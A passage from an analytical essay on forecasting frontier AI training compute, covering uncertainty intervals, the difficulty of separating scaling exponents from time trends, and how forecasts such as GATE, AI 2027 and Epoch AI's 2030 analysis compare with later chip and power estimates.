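| Compute target | 4 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP | 4.1 to 7.4 years |
| Yearly growth of power | 2.7 to 1.5 times | 4.6 to 7.7 years |
| Yearly growth of efficiency | 1.4 to 1.2 times | 5.4 to 6.2 years |
| Present throughput | 1.2 × 10²⁷ to 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP/year | 5.3 to 6.2 years |
| Starting stock | 1.5 × 10²⁷ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.7 years in both cases |

The ranges are judgements. The power range reflects the recent and planned growth of the largest sites, and the target range reflects how much estimates of the compute needed for a longer time horizon differ between the Llama families.

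The target and the growth of power matter most. Tripling the starting stock moves the date by two days.

### A range of dates

To combine these ranges, a forecaster could draw thousands of random inputs and solve for the date each time. A shorter method is to pick a date and ask how likely it is that the total has reached the target by then. When the total has grown many times over,

ln C(t) ≈ ln(E₀P₀) + rt − ln r.

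If the errors in the logarithms are normally distributed and independent, the gap between ln C(t) and ln C* is approximately normal too, with variance

σ²(target) + σ²(throughput) + σ²(r) · (t − 1/r)².

We treat each range in the table as a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the centre. The standard deviation is then (ln 5)/1.645 = 0.98 for the target and (ln 1.5)/1.645 = 0.25 for present throughput. For growth, power contributes 0.175 and efficiency 0.047, which combine to 0.18.

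With these values, the facility has a 5% chance of reaching the target within 3.8 years, a 50% chance within 5.7 and a 95% chance within 8.7. The interval extends about two years before the median and three after it because the error from a wrong growth rate accumulates over time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the target and present throughput before about 6.6 years, and from the growth rate after that.

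The inputs may not be independent. The growth rates of power and efficiency can rise and fall together, because a fleet that stops growing renews its chips more slowly. They can move in opposite directions when chips are scarce. The target may also depend on growth, since developers use compute to look for better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations needed.

| Relationship between the inputs | 90% interval |
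|---|---|
| Independent | 3.8 to 8.7 years |
| Growth of efficiency and power move together (correlation 0.8) | 3.7 to 9.2 years |
| They move in opposite directions (correlation −0.8) | 3.9 to 8.2 years |
| Faster growth goes with a lower target (correlation −0.5) | 3.5 to 9.6 years |

None of these correlations changes the median much. The correlation between growth and the target matters most, because slow growth then tends to coincide with the developer needing more operations.

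The calculation also treats growth as a fixed number that the forecaster happens not to know, while real growth varies from year to year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model this as a random walk with drift and test it on cost data for 53 technologies. In the simplest version of such a model, a forecaster who estimates the average growth from m years of data and looks τ years ahead faces an error variance of

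K² · (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of a single year's growth, in logarithms. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the average. With five years of data and a five-year horizon, the two are equal. The range for r in the example already covers the second term. If yearly shocks to throughput have a standard deviation of 0.3, adding them widens the independent case from 3.8–8.7 years to about 3.7–9.1.

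All of these intervals are too narrow if the model is wrong. They don't account for a sudden stop in power growth, for example, or for the choice between counting all training runs and counting only one.

### Why a smooth record can't reveal the exponent

A forecaster might hope to narrow the range by fitting the model to the past. The trouble is that a power law looks exponential when the quantity inside it grows exponentially. If excess loss is proportional to C^(−κ) and C = C₀ · e^(rt), then

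excess loss ∝ e^(−κrt).

On a logarithmic scale, the loss record is a straight line in time, and its slope gives only the product κr. For example, Lu's κ of 0.048 with efficiency doubling every six months predicts the same loss at every date as a κ of 0.192 with efficiency doubling every two years, if each starting stock matches its own growth rate (h = 1/r). Both models reach 68% of the starting loss after 5.8 years, but the first needs 3,086 times the starting compute and the second needs 7.5 times.

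Measuring compute directly would determine r, but the problem returns if something else has improved at the same time. Suppose better algorithms lower excess loss at a steady rate g. The slope is then κr + g, so a smooth record still provides only one number for two unknowns, κ and g. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study led by Ho mentioned in the previous section, acknowledges this difficulty.

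Economists have long had the same problem with manufacturing costs. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, makes unit cost fall as a power of cumulative production. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time, however much anyone produces. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two are indistinguishable when cumulative production grows exponentially. If cost falls at a rate μ and cumulative production grows at a rate r, cost follows Wright's law with an exponent of

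ω = μ/r,

whether or not production causes the improvement.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using data on 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. For successive past years, they fitted each law to the data up to that year and compared its forecasts with later data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted exponents clustered around Sahal's ratio. Transistors are a clear example in a later dataset, from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). Their cost fell at a rate of 0.498 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.582, so Sahal's ratio is 0.86, and the fitted exponent is 0.85.

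This is partly because adding up production smooths out its fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows at an average rate g with random yearly variation, the variance of growth in the cumulative total is about tanh(g/2) times the variance of growth in production. This ratio is about 2% for a product whose output grows 5% a year. For throughput that grows 2.8 times a year, it is 47%, because recent operations make up most of the total. Cumulative AI compute should therefore preserve more of the fluctuations in throughput than cumulative output does in a slow-growing industry.

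That helps, but probably not enough. In a regression that allows for a time trend, the standard error of the exponent is roughly

σ/(σ_x · √m),

where σ is the yearly scatter in performance, σ_x is the scatter in the growth of compute, and m is the number of years. Suppose σ is 0.1 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, σ_x is 0.2, and there are five years of data. The standard error is then 0.22, larger than the k of 0.168 that such a regression would be trying to measure.

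Both laws give good forecasts as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, because the errors in κ and g then cancel. But predicting what happens after growth changes requires knowing κ and g separately.

### Changes in growth as evidence

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used the way American military production surged, levelled off and then fell during the Second World War. Ford's monthly output of one armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, while the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. Across 152 series on labour productivity, cost data for 523 products and ten price indices, they attribute roughly half of the decline in cost to production experience and half to a time trend, though the balance varied widely between products.

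The war also made reverse causality less of a problem. In peacetime, lower costs raise demand, so production can grow because costs fall. A model from the economist William Nordhaus, used by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, shows how this can mislead. Suppose costs fall at a rate of 0.1 a year for reasons unrelated to production. Demand grows at 0.2 a year regardless of price, and rises another 1% for each 1% fall in price. Production then grows at 0.3 a year, and a regression finds a Wright exponent of one third, although experience contributes nothing. During the war, battlefield needs largely determined demand. Demand for AI compute is not independent in this way at present. Better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more compute, so a correlation between compute and performance could partly reflect the effect of performance on compute.

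Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing models that differ in compute but not in date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, to training compute, with a separate constant for each period. It also tests whether the effect of compute has changed. The estimated coefficients are higher in later periods, but none of the increases is statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the effect is stable, because the coefficient for the first period, 0.642, has a standard error of 0.252, and the test could easily miss a large change.

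Comparing models within a family controls for more, since these models also share their algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds that time horizon grows as about the 0.45 power of compute. A single slope fits both families well, with some flattening at the top. But the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress from this slope has a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37 times a year.

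A lasting change in compute growth would give forecasters another test. The capability of leading models has risen by 0.55 a year while training compute has grown fivefold a year. The table compares three explanations for that rise and shows what each implies if compute growth drops to twofold a year while the part of the rise due to time continues unchanged. The last column gives the time the frontier would then need to repeat the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which takes 1.9 years at the present pace.

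| k | Gain per year from time alone | Yearly gain now | Yearly gain after the slowdown | Time to repeat the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 4.4 years |
| 0.168 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 2.7 years |
| 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 2.4 years |

The three explanations fit the existing trend equally well. Two years after a slowdown, the first would be 0.3 to 0.4 points below the others, about a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The second and third would still be hard to tell apart.

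An uncertainty calculation should take k and the time trend from the same row, not draw them independently.

The time trend may itself depend on compute, so a slowdown at the frontier would not by itself show whether compute has a large direct effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, and that the compute for experiments grows in proportion to the total. Under these assumptions, halving compute growth halves time horizon growth once the rate of algorithmic progress has adjusted. If the model also includes human researchers, whose number keeps growing, the drop is about 45%. On the capability scale, progress in such a model would slow as much as in the first row of the table, even if the direct effect of compute were as small as in the second. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need comparisons within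 model families as well as the record of the frontier.

The slowdown would also have to be long. Even if OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 had stopped all its training, the company would have lost only about 4% of a year's operations. That is far too little to stand out when compute grows fivefold that year.

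## How published forecasts use this structure, and how they have fared

Published forecasts have to assume how much growth in compute matters, because that growth has not slowed for long enough to show it. Five of them combine stocks, flows and a rule for performance in quite different ways. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, is an economic model that simulates how AI takes over work. The scenario *AI 2027* comes with a compute forecast by Romeo Dean. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), also from Epoch AI, estimates the largest training run that would be feasible by 2030. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* by Sharma multiplies power by efficiency, as Lu does.

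| Forecast | What accumulates | What adds to it | How performance enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Chips, and the compute of the largest run | Investment chosen within the model | Share of work tasks that AI can do | Depends on the user's settings |
| AI 2027 | Chips, and the training of one line of models | Chip production | Milestones from a separate forecast | 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 |
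| Epoch AI | Power stations, chips and data | Planned expansion | Comparison with past models | Runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Better algorithms | Experiments | Length of tasks | Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 |
| Sharma | Nothing | Power times efficiency | Comparison with the brain | Runs of 2 × 10³¹ to 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP in 2035 |

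### Projecting the chips

GATE starts from installed capacity. It takes the operations that the world's AI chips could perform in a year and multiplies them by a software factor, S, which equals 1 at the start and rises as algorithms improve. If Z is the product, its law of motion is

dZ/dt = Z · (dS/dt)/S − δZ + I · H · S,

where δ is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, I is investment in new chips, and H is the yearly capacity that a dollar buys. (GATE calls this quantity C, but it is a rate, unlike the cumulative total C(t).) Software gains multiply the whole of Z, while hardware gains appear only in the last term and so reach only new purchases, as in the fleet calculation earlier.

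*GATE* uses a depreciation rate, δ, of about 0.3 a year. If chip purchases stopped and software did not improve, 74% of the capacity would be left after a year. If software instead tripled the value of each operation in that year, effective capacity would grow 2.2-fold with no new chips. The assumed rate of software progress therefore matters more than the depreciation rate.

GATE calculates investment, whereas most forecasts extrapolate it. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, other capital and research to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Expanding quickly costs extra, because chip factories take around two years to build. Research spending raises H and S, but the gains slow as each approaches a ceiling. GATE also limits usable capacity to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on the heat the Earth can get rid of. The chips sold by the end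 of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year at their peak, so this limit will not matter for a long time.

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 is based on the chip supply chain. It assumes that performance per unit of chip area grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and the area produced by a factor of 1.65, so total chip performance grows by a factor of about 2.2. Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production. He thought suppliers could double both each year, but that more difficult manufacturing would offset part of the gain.

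| Year | H100-sized chips produced | Capacity produced, in H100-equivalents | Total capacity, in H100-equivalents | Power for AI worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 2 million | 4 million | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 5 million | 8.5 million | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 9 million | 11 million | 18 million | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 16 million | 25 million | 40 million | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 25 million | 60 million | 100 million | 62 GW |

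An H100-equivalent is enough chips to match the peak speed of one H100. The forecast gives the leading company an average of 4 million of them in 2026. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 30% utilisation, they would perform

4 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 3.16 × 10⁷ s ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

in the year, which Dean rounds to 4 × 10²⁸. Power and efficiency give the same answer. At 700 W per H100-equivalent the company needs 2.8 GW, and each joule yields 4.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. By the same calculation, efficiency in the forecast rises from 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J in 2023 to 5.5 × 10¹¹ in 2027, or 1.24 times a year. That is near the bottom of the range of 1.2 to 1.4 that the hardware evidence supports.

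### From capacity to the largest run

In GATE, the planner decides how much effective compute to devote to training at each moment, D(t), and the largest training run, C_T, grows by that amount:

dC_T/dt = D(t).

*GATE* uses Lu's running total and counts every training operation towards one model. It gives two reasons for this. Developers increasingly train in stages that build on one another, and when compute grows exponentially, the latest additions make up most of the total. As with Lu's total, the second reason holds only while growth is fast. The last nine months account for 82% of the total if effective training compute grows tenfold a year, but only 26% if it grows 1.5 times a year.

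GATE avoids crediting old training with later algorithms because it counts each operation at the value of S when the chips perform it.

AI 2027 assigns each of its fictional models a share of the leading company's chips. For Agent-1, trained from July 2025 to February 2026, the company has 9% of the world's 18 million H100-equivalents and uses 40% of its chips for training. Those roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in eight months. The earlier Agent-0 used 10²⁷ FLOP, and Agent-2 uses 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027.

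The company then stops training large models from scratch. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add 10²⁸ FLOP, almost all of it used to post-train the large model from 2026, bringing the total to 4 × 10²⁸ by December 2027. A running total makes more sense here than in GATE because the parameters carry over from one model to the next.

In its 2030 analysis, Epoch AI estimates how large a single training run each of four constraints would allow, without adding runs together.

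| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays of current hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The range for data is wide because the best model size grows with the amount of data, so compute grows with roughly the square of the number of tokens. Latency limits training because some steps have to happen one after another. A developer can process more tokens at once to make up for the delays, but beyond a certain batch size the extra tokens help less and less.

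Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first limit reached. That is 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama run, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. These gains give a combined factor of 24, so power would have to grow only about 208-fold (5,000/24), to roughly 6 GW.

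Tripling the length of Meta's run would bring it to about seven months, within the nine-month limit. The gain from 8-bit arithmetic is less certain, since DeepSeek reached only 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak, partly because of its model's architecture. Without that gain the run would need 11 GW, more than Epoch AI thought a single campus or local grid was likely to supply.

### From compute to performance

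*GATE* measures performance as the share of work tasks that AI can do. The user chooses T, the effective compute at which AI can do all of them, and a lower threshold, L, at which automation starts to rise above its initial share f₀. Between the two, the share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C_T/L) / log(T/L).

Suppose L is 10³⁰ effective FLOP and T is 10³⁵. Each tenfold increase in training compute between them automates another fifth of the tasks that were not automated at the start. If the largest training run begins at 10²⁷ and grows tenfold a year, automation starts to rise after three years and is complete after eight. Raising T by a factor of ten delays completion by a year at that growth rate, or by about two years if compute grows threefold a year.

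More inference compute can substitute for some training compute. GATE assumes that 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Under that assumption, a model that can use 100 times as much inference compute performs like one with 10 to 100 times the training compute. The substitution is limited to a few orders of magnitude, so it brings forecast dates forward but can't replace growth in training compute.

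A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would exceed GPT-4's compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In its 2030 analysis, Epoch AI suggests by analogy that the advance in ability might be as large, but the calculation does not test this.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has the most explicit link. With Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, X for experiment compute and A for the algorithmic multiplier, its two equations are

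Y = F(A · C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · X^λ.

The exponent λ describes the returns to experiments, and b describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to X^λ/A^b. If A grows too fast, the ratio falls and progress slows, and if A grows too slowly, the ratio rises. Growth settles where numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so that

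growth of A = (λ/b) × growth of X.

Within model families, the time horizon grows as about the 0.45 power of training compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore

0.45 × [growth of C + (λ/b) × growth of X].

Halving the growth of both therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Because the paper assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, it rules out a loop in which AI systems find better algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. Experiments are also a bottleneck in AI 2027, but AI systems doing research still multiply the pace of progress by 4 in early 2027 and by 2,000 at the end of the year. This disagreement explains much of the gap between the two forecasts, and their hardware projections explain very little of it.

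To estimate delays, the slowdown paper uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. It projects that AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the projected delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by two years, and one that was three years away by six.

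The delays get longer if returns to compute diminish, and the model families provide weak evidence that they do. When the paper allows for diminishing returns, the one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

### Energy and efficiency to 2035

Sharma calculates a civilisation's rate of computation by multiplying its power by the share it devotes to computing and by efficiency. He compares this rate with an assumed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the human brain. The comparison is only a reference point, since estimates for the brain vary a hundredfold and equal throughput doesn't imply equal ability.

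For training runs, he starts from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and extrapolates to 2035 at three growth rates. He considers it plausible that the energy used for a run will grow 100- to 1,000-fold in that time. Efficiency has to supply the rest, starting from his figure of 10¹² FLOP/J:

| Scenario | Growth of compute | Run in 2035 (FLOP) | Efficiency needed (FLOP/J) | Yearly growth of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
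| "Current" | 3.51 times a year | 2 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| "Better" | 4.2 times a year | 1 × 10³² | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 to 2.5 times |
| "Optimistic" | 10 times a year | 3 × 10³⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 4.6 to 6.0 times |

Sharma treats the last scenario as a stress test because it runs into the thermodynamic limit. He calls the "Current" scenario feasible with the progress of recent chip generations, but his table shows peak efficiency falling from the B200 to the R200. If efficiency grows 1.2 to 1.4 times a year, the 2035 training run in that scenario would use between 330 and 1,300 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 415 for all the world's data centres in 2024.

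Elsewhere in the paper he gives the three scenarios much lower efficiencies of 10¹³, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. The energy for a run would then have to grow 8,000-fold, 4,000-fold and a million-fold, far more than he considers plausible. The paper is more useful for showing that better chips alone can't keep compute growing at its historical rate until 2035.

### Capacity compared with the forecasts

Forecasts of chips and power have done fairly well so far. Here are Dean's figures for 2025 in AI 2027 beside later estimates, all in H100-equivalents:

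| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million operating |
| Added during 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million sold |
| Growth of the world total in 2025 | 2.1 times | 3 times |
| Average used by the leading company in 2025 | 1 million | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) |

The world estimates come from Epoch AI, which assumes that chips start operating three to six months after they are sold. The 13 million is calculated from the total and its growth. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the number grew exponentially at a steady rate between those dates, it averaged 0.9 million over the year.

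Dean's world total was close partly because two errors offset each other. He forecast a stock of 8.5 million at the end of 2024, but a stock that tripled in a year to 20 million must have started at about 6.7 million. Growth was also faster than he expected. Some of the difference in the starting stock may come from the data, as Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* warns that its chip ownership records are weaker before 2023.

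The forecast of 15 GW of power for 2025 is hard to judge precisely, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the estimate of over 10 GW that The Decoder reported in January 2026.

Dean's forecast for 2026 looks too low for the world as a whole. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's trend, cumulative sales would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, against Dean's forecast of 40 million. For the leading company, the forecast implies an average of 2.8 GW in 2026, which is within the 2.4 to 3 GW that Anthropic's third-quarter spending would have paid for, by the estimate given earlier. OpenAI's plan for 2027, which Epoch AI quotes as "low double-digit" gigawatts, matches the 10 GW that Dean expected for December of that year.

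Power has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024, when it projected that the power available to AI data centres in the United States would grow 47% a year, to about 30 GW in 2030. The power available to OpenAI tripled in 2025. Colossus 2, the largest site in November 2026, had already passed 1 GW, the low end of Epoch AI's range for a campus in 2030. Including cooling and other overheads, it could draw about 1.6 GW. The power of the largest site would have to grow only 1.4 times a year from that level to reach 6 GW by the end of 2030.

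*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects a slowdown in compute growth that has not begun, so the delays it forecasts remain untested. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### The largest run fell behind

Forecasts of the largest single run have done worse, as far as outsiders can tell. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which assesses the project's own scenario, finds compute growth mostly on pace, with one possible exception. The project's best guess is that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. In AI 2027, the leading company finished a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026. The largest run in Epoch AI's estimates, for Grok 4, used an eighth of that.

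Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, in a year when the company's computing power quadrupled. According to the AI Futures Project, outsiders generally guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are different continuations of one base model, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If that is right, GATE's assumption that training is continuous fits those models fairly well. It doesn't fit GPT-4.5, whose training compute apparently didn't carry over to GPT-5.

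The forecast missed mainly because it overestimated the share of compute that goes into a training run. At 30% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could have performed 8.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, close to the forecast's 10²⁸. Dean assumed that 40% of the leading company's compute would go to training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024, or about 7% of all its compute spending. At the same 7% share, all final runs in 2025 would total 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the compute used to train Grok 4. Even with a nearly perfect forecast of the chips, assuming 40% could therefore overestimate the largest run by a factor of six.

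Performance kept improving even as the size of training runs stalled. The AI Futures Project finds that METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. Progress was slower than forecast on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%. The project estimates that progress across all its quantitative predictions has been about 65% as fast as forecast.

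The 65% average gives each category equal weight. Weighting the 15 predictions equally, seven of which are about compute, raises the average to 75%. Since the project was grading itself, the individual comparisons are more informative than the average. The project extrapolated the 65% figure, allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, and moved the scenario's takeoff (from fully automated coding to superintelligence) from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

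The time horizons are a problem for any forecast that ties performance to the largest run. The equation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes this concrete. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b, from a related model that also includes researchers. If training and experiment compute both grow fourfold a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of

e^(0.45 × 1.95 × ln 4) ≈ 3.4

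a year and doubles about every seven months, which matches the historical trend. If only experiments grow and the largest run stays the same size, the factor is 1.8 and doubling takes 14 months. The time horizon showed no such slowdown in 2025.

One explanation is that reasoning models brought a one-time gain from post-training that the equation does not include. Total R&D compute may also be a better predictor than the largest run, which is how the paper applies its equation. The evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason that a smooth record can't determine the scaling exponent. Either way, a forecaster who predicted ability from the size of the largest run would have been too pessimistic about 2025. Models have continued to improve since, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

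### What outsiders can't check

All of this depends on estimates of single training runs, which have become scarce. Epoch AI says it has limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. The AI Futures Project describes its uncertainty about the largest run as extremely wide. An apparent pause in growth could therefore mean either that developers stopped making runs larger or that they stopped disclosing enough to show the growth.

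Outsiders can estimate capacity more easily than its use, because chip makers report sales, power companies build visible connections and developers disclose some totals. They have less information about how companies divide that capacity between pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and customers, or how fully they use each part. GATE's effective compute is even harder to check because S depends on algorithms that the leading developers keep secret.

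Estimates for 2026 models are rough. Sharma uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a typical figure for the year's largest training runs, but this is an order-of-magnitude estimate and is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was released in 2025. The trend behind Epoch AI's 2030 projection implies about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026.

OpenAI's disclosed capacity gives another way to bound the answer. A single run using 7% of a year's chip time on the company's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at 40% utilisation, would total 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run using 80% of the chips for nine months at the same utilisation would total 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI may not have carried out any run larger than Grok 4's.

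That upper figure is about 25 times Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is two years of progress at growth of five times a year. If the largest run is still at the bottom of this range, compute has to grow about 4.3 times a year, close to its historical rate, to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If it is at the top, growth of about twice a year would be enough.
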